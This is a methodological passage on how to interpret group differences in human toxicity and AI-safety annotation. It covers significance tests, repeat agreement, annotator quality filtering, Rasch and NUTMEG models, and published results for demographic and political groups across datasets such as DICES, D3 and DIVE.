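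### The significance test for apunim

To test apunim, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos calculate the same statistic for each random division and use Student's t-test to compare the real value with the average of the random ones. The test divides by a standard error, which shrinks as the number of observations grows. The observations here are random divisions, so the analyst can shrink the standard error by drawing more of them, limited only by computing time.

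Suppose the random values average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the real group has an apunim of 0.01. This is ordinary, since about 42% of random groups would score higher. With 100 random divisions, the standard error is $0.05/\sqrt{100} = 0.005$, so $t$ is 2.0 and the p-value is about 0.05. With 1,000 random divisions of the same labels, $t$ is 6.3 and the p-value is far below 0.001. The library uses 100 random divisions by default, and its documentation recommends more for accuracy.

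The software may not compute p-values the way the paper describes. The p-values in the library's example are 0.11 and 0.13, but a t-test like the paper's, with 100 divisions, would put both groups more than 20 standard errors from the random average and give p-values close to zero. The release that produced this output may have divided by the standard deviation of the random values, which, unlike the standard error, doesn't shrink with more draws. Until someone checks the code for a particular release, its p-values are hard to trust, whether high or low.

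An ordinary permutation test avoids the problem by counting how many random values are at least as extreme as the real one. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried one first but abandoned it because it took too long to run. Their random divisions have another weakness that changing the test wouldn't fix. They redraw the random groups for every comment, while the real group keeps the same members throughout. In DICES-350, one annotator with unusual habits affects the real group's nDFU on all 350 conversations, but that person's influence averages out in the random groups. The random values will then vary too little, and real groups will look unusual too often. Shuffling whole profiles among annotators, as Prabhakaran and colleagues do, gives each random group the same members across the dataset.

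### How many annotators polarization needs

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also estimated how many annotators the method requires. They drew samples of different sizes from each item's annotators, calculated the observed polarization 30 times for each size, and looked at how much it varied. Beyond about 20 annotators per item, adding more made little difference.

This figure of 20 annotators comes from DICES alone, because the other two datasets rarely have more than six annotators per comment. Most DICES conversations are unpolarized, so divisive comments could need larger samples. The analysis also used a single question about bias with three possible answers, and a 5-point scale has more histogram bars to estimate. The 20 annotators are also the total for each item. Divided equally among five ethnic groups, they leave four in each, one more than the minimum for calculating nDFU. A stable estimate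 for a particular group would probably require about 20 members of that group on every item.

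## Telling a shared group view from unreliable or stricter rating

Suppose the women in a pool agree with one another more than random groups of the same size do, and their normalized cross-kappa with men is well below 1. They may share a view of toxicity that men don't hold, or they may rank comments as men do but have a lower threshold. If only their GAI is high, they may have been more careful. A single round of labels often isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The extra evidence is fairly easy to collect, but some of it has to be planned before labelling starts.

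### Asking the same people twice

The most direct way to find out whether a label would recur is to ask the same person again. Agreement between a person's first and second labels is called intra-annotator agreement, or repeat agreement. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), one of the few works on hate speech to recommend measuring it, points out that people needn't agree about the best flavour of ice cream, but each of them should usually give the same answer twice. Projects rarely check this. *Consistency is Key* searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported repeat agreement, over half of them about machine translation.

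The experiment in *Consistency is Key* used 50 items from each of four English datasets, chosen because the original annotators had disagreed on them. Crowd workers in the United States labelled the items twice, two weeks apart. Thirty people started and 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Share of disagreement from stable differences |
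|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the other two. Suppose each person has a fixed probability $p$ of calling a given comment offensive on any occasion. Then

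$$2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = 2\,\overline{p(1-p)} + 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

where the bars are averages over people. The left side is the chance that two people disagree, the first term on the right is the chance that one person disagrees with themselves, and the last term comes from lasting differences between people. For offensive language, 31.7% is 25.6% plus 6.1%. About four fifths of the disagreement between people was therefore no more than each person's disagreement with themselves.

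That figure is striking, but it comes from only 50 comments, all chosen because they were contested. It would overstate the stable share if people remembered and repeated their first answers, and understate it if they had truly changed their minds. The two-week interval is a compromise between these problems. Two earlier studies that compared intervals both found that people became less consistent as the interval grew.

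The inconsistency doesn't seem to come from a few bad workers. Individual workers agreed with their own earlier ratings 67.5% to 81.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 items per worker, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. An earlier hate speech task on the same platform had nearly the same average agreement, 74.5%.

Repeat labels can be used in a group comparison if repeat agreement and within-group agreement are on the same chance-corrected scale. In the 50-comment example, each careless member of group B mislabelled a fifth of the comments. If they labelled everything again with the same error rate, each would agree with their own earlier labels 68% of the time, a kappa of 0.36. Group B's alpha was 0.37, so its members disagree with each other about as much as with themselves, and carelessness is enough to explain the low alpha.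 In the other case, where group B had a different view, repeat agreement would be close to 1. If repeat agreement is high and within-group agreement is low, the members have stable opinions or thresholds that differ within the group.

Twenty repeated comments per person are enough to estimate repeat agreement for a group but not for an individual. With repeat agreement near 75%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for one person and about 2 for a group of 22. The group's error is somewhat larger than that because repeats of the same comment aren't independent. The repeated comments should be a random sample. If they aren't, the analyst should recalculate within-group agreement on those comments.

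*Consistency is Key* proposes interpreting agreement between people alongside repeat agreement. Low agreement between people combined with high repeat agreement suggests differing perspectives, and low values of both suggest ambiguous items or poor work. To test this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but the categories had no significant relation to either kind of agreement. The researchers' own kappa was only 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for the phrase task, so their categories were unlikely to predict much, and the proposal remains more untested than refuted.

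Low repeat agreement also doesn't distinguish slips from ambiguous items, though looking at which labels annotators confuse may help. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes sentiment labels for political text in Setswana, where kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over successive batches. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels throughout, which the paper attributes to indirect criticism in the language. In the late batches every kind of confusion increased, which the paper attributes to a failing process, including people labelling without paying attention. Because negative–neutral confusion grew too, the pattern doesn't cleanly separate ambiguous text from a failing process.

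### Control items and quality scores

An annotator who clicks "not toxic" every time has perfect raw repeat agreement. Control items with obvious answers catch this person if some of the answers are "toxic" (D3's control items were all plainly inoffensive). The answers also have to be obvious to every group, so a reclaimed slur would be a bad control item. Comparing pass rates between groups is worthwhile before removing anyone.

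Quality scores estimate each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves, so they don't require known answers. CrowdTruth, a set of measures for crowdsourced labels, gives each annotator a worker quality score from 0 to 1 based on how much they agree with the other annotators. It scores annotators, items and labels together to avoid blaming an annotator for disagreements about an ambiguous item, or calling an item ambiguous because poor annotators labelled it.

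Pandita and colleagues removed everyone with a score below 0.1, a cut-off they chose after looking at the distribution of scores. This took out 25 people from the YouTube labels and 17 from the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan labels. They then recalculated agreement.

| Group | Within-group agreement | Cross-kappa | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twitter, Reddit and 4chan* | | | |
| Men | 0.235 → 0.291 | 0.259 → 0.291 | 0.91 → 1.00 |
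| Women | 0.283 → 0.297 | 0.251 → 0.285 | 1.13 → 1.04 |
| Republican men | 0.155 → 0.372 | 0.221 → 0.274 | 0.70 → 1.36 |
| *YouTube* | | | |
| Democratic women | 0.167 → 0.305 | 0.161 → 0.222 | 1.04 → 1.37 |
| Independent women | 0.154 → 0.110 | 0.149 → 0.174 | 1.03 → 0.63 |

The gap between men and women on the first set of labels mostly closes, which fits the earlier suggestion that the women were only more consistent. The result for Republican men is more worrying, because removing 17 of at most 1,250 annotators reversed it. They seemed to have little in common before the removal and a strong shared view afterwards. Few comments have labels from two Republican men, so one or two people can have a large effect on their agreement.

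The higher agreement doesn't prove that the removed people were careless. The score is higher for people who agree with others, so removing low scorers raises agreement whatever the reason for their scores. On the YouTube labels, seven results became significant after the removal and seven stopped being significant, about as many changes as Pandita and colleagues would expect from false positives alone.

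Filtering on a score of this kind can also remove a minority view. Suppose eight of ten careful annotators hold one view and two hold another, and people with different views agree at 0.20. Averaged over the other nine, agreement is 0.82 for a member of the majority and 0.29 for a member of the minority. A majority member who guessed on 65% of the comments would also get 0.29, so no cut-off on this average can keep the two careful dissenters and drop the guesser. CrowdTruth's weights would change these numbers, but people who agree with others would still score higher, and Pandita and colleagues warn that removing low scorers can remove disagreement.

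Twelve of the 17 people removed from the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan labels were Republicans. If Republicans made up half the pool, at least 12 of the 17 would be Republicans by chance about 7% of the time. If they made up a third, that would happen about 0.2% of the time. On the YouTube labels, the removals were almost even across the three political groups. So the score doesn't always remove more people from one group than from the others, but a project should count removals by group every time.

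Scoring people against their own group is fairer. In the example with ten annotators, the two dissenters would each get 1.00 and the guesser 0.35. This works only if the recorded groups match the differences in view, and someone who dissents within their own group would still score low for disagreeing. It would be safer still to base removals on evidence that doesn't depend on agreement, such as control items, repeat labels and working speed, and to report the results with and without the people removed.

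### Stricter without ranking differently

Repeat labels and control items can't detect a difference in strictness, because a strict annotator can be perfectly careful. Suppose groups A and B label the same 20 comments, and the members of each group agree with one another on every comment. Group A labels ten comments toxic, and group B labels those ten and five others toxic. The groups disagree on a quarter of the comments, and expected disagreement is $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.50$, so cross-kappa is 0.50. Each group's GAI is 2.0, which looks like strong evidence of separate views.

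| | Version 1 of the running example | Stricter group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only group A says toxic | 3 comments | 0 comments |
| Only group B says toxic | 3 comments | 5 comments |
| Pairs of comments ranked in opposite order | 9 | 0 |
| Cross-kappa | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Highest cross-kappa possible | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GAI of each group | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Cross-kappa and GAI are similar in the two cases, but the disagreements differ in direction. In version 1, group A finds comment 15 worse than comment 18, and group B finds the reverse. When group B is stricter, the two groups don't rank any pair of comments in opposite orders.

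The highest possible cross-kappa, given how often each group says "toxic", is

$$1 - \frac{|p_A - p_B|}{p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A)}$$

If the observed value equals this maximum, as it does for the stricter group B, a difference in threshold can explain the whole gap. Real groups are seldom unanimous, so rating slips will create some disagreements in both directions and keep the observed value below the maximum. Counting the disagreements in each direction is still useful before calling a gap a difference of view.

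A one-sided pattern doesn't rule out a shared view either. If the five extra comments all mock the religion of group B's members, the group is objecting to that mockery in particular, not applying a lower threshold to everything. When group A is unanimous, yes-or-no labels can't distinguish these explanations, but ratings on a scale can. If group B is just stricter overall, the five comments should be the ones group A rates just below its own threshold.

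### Measuring discernment apart from scale use

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* tries to separate how people use a scale from how well their scores follow the severity of harm. It needs a yes-or-no reference for which items are harmful, taken either from trained experts or from annotators outside the group. It then calculates two measures. For a scale from 0 to 4, monotonic precision area (MPA) is

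$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left(P_s - \max_{j \le i} P_j\right)$$

where $P_s$ is the share of items scored $s$ that are harmful according to the reference. It is high if each step up the scale brings a larger share of harmful items. Negative totals count as 0. Weighted recall area (WRA) is

$$\text{WRA} = \sum_{s=0}^{4} \Pr(S = s \mid \text{harmful})\,\Pr(S < s \mid \text{harmless})$$

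which is the probability that a harmful item picked at random has a higher score than a harmless one.

Only WRA is free of strictness. Here are three invented groups that all separate harmful from harmless items perfectly and use the whole scale:

| Scores for harmless items | Scores for harmful items | MPA | WRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 to 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

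MPA falls by a third if a group sets its cutoff near either end of the scale. The study presents balanced use of the scale as part of what MPA should reward, but because of this drop, a low MPA alone isn't enough to show that a group is poor at ordering harms.

In the study's results on DIVE, a set of ratings of AI-generated images, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA when experts were the reference, but their WRA was similar to other groups'. The study concludes that these groups tell harmful from harmless images about as well as others do but don't order finer differences as the experts' guidelines would. They may also just use the middle of the scale differently. For example, the share of images that experts called unsafe didn't rise consistently as East Asian annotators' scores went from 1 to 3.

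The choice of reference also changed which groups scored lowest. Groups of Black annotators had the lowest values on both measures when the other crowd annotators supplied the reference, but not when the experts did. More likely than not, Black annotators saw harms that the rest of the crowd missed and the expert guidelines covered, which is roughly the study's own interpretation. Poor discernment is a less plausible explanation, since it should produce low values against both references.

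*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* advises against using its measures to exclude groups with low values, but it suggests selecting the most responsive annotators from every group. This has a similar risk to removing people with low CrowdTruth scores. If the reference comes from expert guidelines, the selected annotators will be those whose judgements are closest to the guidelines, and the group's distinctive views may be lost even though the group is still represented.

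Rasch models instead estimate strictness directly. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted one to the answers of five randomly chosen DICES-350 annotators on 100 conversations. The annotators' severity ranged over 2.49 logits, the units of log-odds. If the annotator most ready to report harm had even odds of choosing the more harmful of two adjacent answers, the annotator least ready to do so would choose it about 8% of the time. By the paper's formula, the annotator it calls most severe was the one *least* ready to report harm, which reverses everyday usage, as in Sachdeva and Boudol's work. Pairs of annotators gave exactly the same answer between 28% and 63% of the time.

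Yet each of the five annotators seemed consistent by their own standard, judging by a statistic called infit. Infit compares the size of a person's unexpected answers with the size the model predicts, after allowing for that person's severity. Values near 1 are good, and theirs ranged from 0.89 to 1.16. A low agreement coefficient would not have shown that the annotators judged steadily but used different thresholds.

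However, infit is a relative measure. If all five people were equally careless, the model would estimate smaller differences between the conversations, and each person's infit would still be close to 1. The analysis also found that the six safety questions don't measure a single kind of harm, so a single number is a weaker summary of a person's severity. With only five people, the analysis can't show anything about demographic groups.

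People also differ in how much of the scale they use. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used a Rasch model that estimates this as well as severity. Of the 15 people in their data who rated AI-written summaries of news articles, one stood out for keeping to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for severity and scale use put a different system at the top of the quality ranking, though without known true scores we can't tell whether the new ranking is better. They stress that the design needs overlap between annotators and items. D3's separate batches lack this overlap, so a model can compare strictness across them only by assuming that the batches or their annotators are alike on average.

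To compare groups, an analyst can fit one model to everyone's ratings and look for differences that strictness doesn't explain. Niu and colleagues describe a bias analysis that compares observed scores with the scores expected from each person's strictness. If group B calls certain comments toxic more often than expected from its strictness, and others less often, the groups rank those comments differently. For the stricter group B above, the observed scores would be close to the expected ones. In version 1, they would differ noticeably for all of comments 15 to 20.

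### Estimating group views and carelessness together

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, propose a model that estimates each group's view and each annotator's reliability at the same time. An older model called MACE assumes that every item has one true label and treats other answers as errors. NUTMEG allows each group its own true label for each item. The probability that annotator $j$, from group $k$, gives item $i$ the label $a$ is

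$$\Pr(A_{ij}=a) = \theta_j\,\mathbb{1}[a = T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

Here $T_{ik}$ is the group's true label and $\theta_j$ is the annotator's competence. With probability $\theta_j$, the annotator gives the group's label. Otherwise the annotator "spams", choosing a label by personal habit, $\xi_j$. "Spam" covers any departure from the group's label, deliberate or not.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data where they knew the truth, with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed on more items, MACE and the other older methods got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of the minority's labels. Raising the average rate of spam from 0 to 25% lowered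 NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority by about 4 points.

The size of the minority made a large difference. In a second test, the groups disagreed on 20% of items. With a minority of 30% and five labels per item, accuracy for the minority was 92%, but anyone who knew the majority's true labels could already reach 80% by copying them. With a minority of 10%, the same accuracy would require more than 15 labels per item. At five labels per item, 59% of the items would have no label from that minority.

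NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups when there was little of it, and underestimated it when there was a lot. Ivey and colleagues attribute this to stray labels, which have more effect at the extremes. The model's starting assumptions probably contribute too. They treat every true label as equally likely and independent between groups, which implies that, before any data are considered, two groups disagree on half of yes-or-no items. Groups of toxicity annotators probably disagree on far fewer, so the error would exaggerate the difference between them. A simple precaution is to rerun the model with group membership shuffled and check how much disagreement it estimates between the random groups.

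Strictness is a bigger problem because NUTMEG doesn't model it. If group B is stricter than group A, NUTMEG will give the groups different true labels on the comments that only B calls toxic, just as it would if the groups held different views. If one annotator is stricter than the rest of their group, the model will estimate a lower competence for them. Suppose a group calls ten of 20 comments toxic, and one member calls the same ten toxic and five more. The best fit gives this member a competence of about 0.5 and a tendency to answer "toxic" when spamming, although they rank the comments exactly as the group does. The model can also underrate members of a subgroup with its own view, because it allows only one true label per group.

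Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data using POPQUORN, which has ratings of offensiveness and politeness along with the annotators' age, race, gender and education. They trained classifiers to predict each group's labels and tested them on the labels of annotators who weren't in the training data. This is a good test of a shared view because new members of the group should hold it too. NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than the alternatives for politeness, but the methods did not differ significantly for offensiveness.

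Ivey and colleagues interpret the offensiveness result as a sign that the groups did not differ systematically in those data. When they read the examples, they found more personal disagreements, such as whether an encouraging remark containing a swear word is offensive. Their interpretation is plausible, but differences too small for the classifiers to learn would give the same result.

### From the pattern to the likeliest explanation

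The table below combines these kinds of evidence. "High" and "low" are relative to the other figures, not to a fixed cut-off. Nobody has tested these combinations together, so each explanation is tentative and needs the check listed beside it. If within-group agreement is close to zero, the project needs more labels before it can use the table.

| Within-group agreement | Normalized cross-kappa | Repeat agreement | Label frequencies | Likeliest explanation | Next check |
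|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High in both groups | Near 1 | High | Similar | The groups judge the items alike | See whether everyone is following a crude rule, such as flagging swear words |
| Low in both groups | Near 1 | Low, close to within-group agreement | Similar | Slips, or items that are ambiguous for everyone | Use control items, and see whether the inconsistency sits on particular items |
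| Low in both groups | Near 1 | Well above within-group agreement | Similar | Lasting personal differences that don't follow this grouping | Estimate each person's strictness, then try other attributes |
| Low in one group | Near 1 | Low in that group | Either | Carelessness or difficulty in that group | Compare control items, working speed and comprehension |
| Low in one group | Near or below 1 | High in both groups | Either | Subgroups, or varied strictness, inside that group | Look for clusters of annotators who agree with each other |
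| High in both groups | Well below 1 | High | Different, with disagreements mostly in one direction | A difference in strictness | Fit a Rasch model, and see whether the extra items share a topic |
| High in both groups | Well below 1 | High | Similar, with disagreements in both directions | A shared group view | Run a permutation test, then repeat the comparison with new members of each group |

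## What the measures have found in toxicity and safety datasets

Published values of within-group agreement, cross-kappa and GAI cover at least five sets of toxicity and safety labels. One of these, DIVE, dates from 2025. The results for the other four are from 2024 and concern even older comments and conversations.

| Dataset | Material | Annotators | Items | Labels per item | Average agreement |
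|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Chatbot conversations | 104 | 350 | 104 | 0.17 |
| D3 | Social media comments | 4,309 | 4,554 | At least 24 | 0.11 |
| YouTube | Comments on US cable news videos | 726 | 2,338 | 19 (median) | 0.16 |
| Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | Comments | 803 | 5,000 | 3 (median) | 0.26 |
| DIVE | AI-generated images with their prompts | 637 | 1,000 | About 32 | 0.24 |

The last column is agreement between any two annotators, regardless of group. Rastogi and colleagues published the DIVE value, and the other values are estimates from published group values.

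Normalized cross-kappa helps tell a distinctive view from unusual consistency, but calculating it requires the agreement among everyone outside the group, which the papers don't report. We can estimate this for DICES-350. Its 104 annotators form 5,356 pairs, and averaging the published gender figures over those pairs gives an overall agreement of 0.173. The age and race figures give the same result. Removing the pairs that include a member of the group leaves an estimate for everyone else. We calculated the normalized values below from published figures; the papers don't report them. They have no uncertainty intervals, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

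### Men and women

Men and women ranked the items almost identically in four of the five datasets. Normalized cross-kappa is 1.00 in D3 and between 0.99 and 1.01 in DICES-350, DIVE and the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan labels, as the GAIs for those three implied. The significant GAI that Pandita and colleagues found for women in the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan labels therefore mostly reflects greater consistency among women. Men were more consistent than women in DICES-350 and on YouTube.

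Two groups can rank items alike and still give different ratings. In DIVE, when people rated how harmful they personally found each image, from 0 to 4, women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. When they rated how harmful others would find it, the averages were closer, at 1.33 for women and 1.24 for men. Rastogi and colleagues also simulated small safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings of each image from women and five from men. The women's panels flagged 9 to 14 more images than the men's for each type of harm, and they also flagged most of the images that the men's panels did. A difference in strictness would produce this pattern, and the pattern is consistent with the normalized value of 0.99.

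The exception is YouTube, where normalized cross-kappa between men and women is about 0.90. Removing annotators with low quality scores leaves it at 0.90, so a few careless people probably aren't responsible. A difference in strictness alone could explain it only if the difference were large, for example if one gender called 50% of comments offensive and the other 72%. The comments came from news channels with political audiences, and men and women may disagree more about politics than about insults in general.

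D3's "other" gender category has a GAI of 2.17, and Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that projects should prioritize recruiting non-binary annotators. That may be a good idea for other reasons, but only about six pairs of annotators in the category would have worked on the same comments. With 35 comments per pair, the standard error of their agreement is at least 0.07, so their agreement of 0.21 isn't clearly above the average of 0.11. In the published tables, the category's GAI is significant only before correction, although the text describes it as significant after correction.

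Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that women in several D3 regions have high GAIs even though women overall do not. For example, North American women have a GAI of 1.31, but so does North America as a whole, which suggests that the women's value has more to do with where they live than with their gender. Women have a higher GAI than men in five of the eight regions and a lower one in the other three.

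### Race and ethnicity

In DICES-350, no age group or gender had a GAI significantly different from that of random groups. Race mattered more, especially in combination with gender. DIVE can be used to test whether these results recur.

| Group | People in DICES-350 | GAI, DICES-350 | Normalized, DICES-350 | GAI, DIVE | Normalized, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 1.26 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
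| White women | 16 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| Black men | 7 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Black women | 16 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Latine men | 10 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Latine women | 12 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 12 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.91, 1.02 | 1.03, 1.00 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.54 | 1.17 | 1.05, 1.15 | 0.97, 0.95 |

DIVE splits Asian annotators into East Asian and South Asian, and the table lists them in that order. DIVE's normalized values use the whole pool's agreement instead of the outsiders'.

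Most groups' GAIs differ between DICES-350 and DIVE. White men have the highest GAI in DICES-350 but an ordinary one in DIVE, while White women's GAI is well below 1 in DICES-350 and well above 1 in DIVE. Black women have almost the same GAI in both datasets, but apparently for different reasons. They agree with outsiders as well as their consistency would allow in DICES-350, but somewhat less well in DIVE. The datasets differ in ways that could matter. DICES-350 has text conversations, three possible labels and annotators from the United States, while DIVE has images, a 5-point scale and some annotators from the United Kingdom.

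The normalized values also change the interpretation of DICES-350. Latine women and Black women both have significant GAIs above 1, but their normalized values are 1.00, so they seem to be judging roughly the same thing as other raters more consistently, rather than sharing a distinct view. Only White men have a normalized value well below 1. Their GAI of 1.26 is the product of about 1.12 for their difference from other raters and 1.13 for their greater consistency.

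White men's stronger preference for "safe" would lower normalized cross-kappa only to about 0.98, so it explains little of the drop to 0.89. They may also have objected to different conversations, but with only nine men it is hard to be sure.

White annotators also stand out on other measures in DICES-350. In the published tables, six values remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Four are for White men, one is for White annotators as a whole, and one is for Latine women, whose agreement with outsiders is unusually high. The significant value for White annotators as a whole is their voting agreement of 0.552, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for Asian, Black and Latine annotators. A panel of White annotators would therefore reach a different verdict from everyone else more often than a panel from any of those three groups would.

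In DIVE, the strongest results are for younger Black annotators.

| Black annotators in DIVE | Within-group agreement | Cross-kappa | GAI | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 27 | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 | 0.84 |
| Aged 28 to 43 | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 | 0.87 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.241 | 0.226 | 1.06 | 0.94 |

The first two GAIs remain significant after correction and come from high agreement within the groups. The oldest group of Black annotators differs from other people too, agreeing with outsiders slightly less than the younger two groups do. Its GAI is low because its members also agree less with each other.

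Differences in strictness could account for part of this. Black annotators gave the highest average rating for personal harm, 1.20, and White annotators the lowest, 0.77. But Rastogi and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between all 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and the correlations involving Black annotators were generally lower. A uniform difference in strictness would barely affect a rank correlation. Noise would lower it, but younger Black annotators are unusually consistent, so their lower correlations more likely reflect a real difference in what they find harmful.

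In the simulated panels, South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators each flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that everyone else's panels would probably pass. White panels would miss 17 that other panels would flag. The choice of panel would therefore affect the safety review of roughly 4% to 6% of the 450 images in DIVE's bias category. The share might be smaller in ordinary use, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images that had divided trained safety raters.

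### Apunim's results for race and gender

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied apunim, which compares polarization within a group with polarization within random groups, to DICES-350 and three other datasets. In DICES-350, apunim was significant for two groups, Asian annotators (0.066) and African American annotators (−0.043).

Under the published formula, these values mean that Asian annotators were more divided among themselves than random groups were, and African American annotators were less divided. The GAIs, 0.87 for Asian annotators and 1.06 for Black annotators, are consistent with this reading but conflict with the paper's verbal explanation of the signs. This slightly supports the formula, but neither GAI is significant.

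The two analyses also used different labels. Apunim's values come from one question about bias and all 123 annotators, while the GAIs combine every safety question and leave out the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues removed.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that ethnicity and gender consistently cause polarization. For ethnicity, the results are consistent only in that some group usually reaches significance.

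| Group | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | Sap | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | −0.043 | 0.091 | – | 0.207 |
| Asian | 0.066 | – | – | – |
| Latino | – | −0.133 | – | – |
| White | – | −0.120 | – | – |
| Men | – | 0.028 | 0.091 | – |
| Women | – | −0.025 | −0.244 | – |

A dash marks a value that wasn't significant or that the main results don't list. DICES-990 is a companion dataset of 990 conversations with about 73 annotators each. The Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments come from the Kumar dataset. African American annotators look less divided than random groups in DICES-350 but more divided in DICES-990 and the Kumar data. In both datasets where gender was significant, women were less divided than random groups and men were more divided.

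Many of these values are tiny, and the significance test behind them can make a trivial difference look significant. The largest, 0.532 for transgender annotators in the Kumar data, has a listed support of only 31, so we can't conclude much from it about how transgender people see toxicity.

### Region and age

In D3, grouping annotators by region gave the most consistent evidence of different views. Six of the eight regions had a GAI significantly above 1, and three of those remained significant after correction.

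| Region | Within-group agreement | Cross-kappa | GAI | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | 0.84 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 | 0.93 |
| Arab culture | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.17 | 0.96 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
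| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The normalized values are calculated on the assumption that three annotators from each region labelled every comment. They are all below 1, as we would expect if region affects what people find offensive or how readily they say so.

The Sinosphere has a GAI of 1.00, which suggests no association, and Prabhakaran and colleagues list it among the regions without a significant one. But its normalized cross-kappa is about the same as North America's, and its raw cross-kappa is the lowest of the eight regions, significantly so even after correction. Annotators from the Sinosphere seem to differ from everyone else about as much as North Americans do, but they also agree less with each other, so the difference cancels out in the GAI ratio. A project that used GAI alone to decide where to recruit annotators would probably leave them out.

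In D3, GAI differs by age, but normalized cross-kappa barely does. Annotators aged 18 to 30 have a GAI of 1.07 and a normalized cross-kappa of 1.00, while those aged 30 to 50 have values of 0.85 and 1.03. Both GAI values remain significant after correction. The younger annotators were more consistent, perhaps because they were more attentive or more used to this kind of content, but there is no sign that they ranked the comments differently. For age alone, normalized cross-kappa is between 0.96 and 1.04 for every group in DICES-350, D3 and DIVE.

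The most extreme GAI in D3 is 2.23, for annotators over 50 from the Sinosphere. Their within-group agreement is 0.137 and their cross-kappa is 0.061, which gives a normalized value of about 0.5. If that value is right, they have a very different idea of offensiveness from other annotators.

There are reasons to doubt this result, though. The group has 104 people, but if the project assigned batches at random, only about 41 pairs of them would have worked on the same comments. The pattern across ages is also odd, because a generational difference would more naturally show up as a steady change. For people from the Sinosphere, the GAI is 1.03 at ages 18 to 30, 0.41 at 30 to 50, and 2.23 over 50. Older people don't stand out in other regions either, where GAIs for the over-50s range from 0.61 in the Indian cultural sphere to 1.30 in Sub-Saharan Africa, none of them significant. The result remained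 significant after correction, so chance may not fully explain it, but it needs repeating with more older annotators per comment.

### Political groups

Pandita and colleagues calculated the same measures for Democrats, Republicans and Independents on two datasets, which makes it easy to see what recurs.

| Group | GAI, YouTube | GAI, Twitter, Reddit and 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.19 | 1.10 |
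| Republicans | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Independents | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Democratic men | 1.15 | 0.64 |
| Democratic women | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Republican men | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Republican women | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| Independent men | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| Independent women | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The three broad groups stay on the same side of 1 in both datasets, with Republicans below it and the other two above. Among the combined groups, Republican women are significantly above 1 in both datasets, while Democratic men and Independent women move from above 1 to below it. Results for the smaller groups are uncertain in the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan labels, because most of these groups would have only about 20 pairs of people who labelled the same comments. Even the low value for Republicans in these labels depends on 17 annotators with low quality scores. Removing them raises it from 0.78 to 1.12.

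Pandita and colleagues report how much each of the three groups agrees with everyone else, but not how much Democrats and Republicans agree with each other. With three groups, those figures are enough to estimate the agreement for each pair, assuming each group's share of the labels matches its share of the annotators.

On YouTube, normalized cross-kappa is about 0.82 between Democrats and Republicans, 0.90 between Democrats and Independents, and 1.08 between Republicans and Independents. By this measure, Democrats agree less with the other two groups than those groups agree with each other, and they agree least with Republicans. The significant GAI for Independents, 1.17, mostly reflects their agreement with one another.

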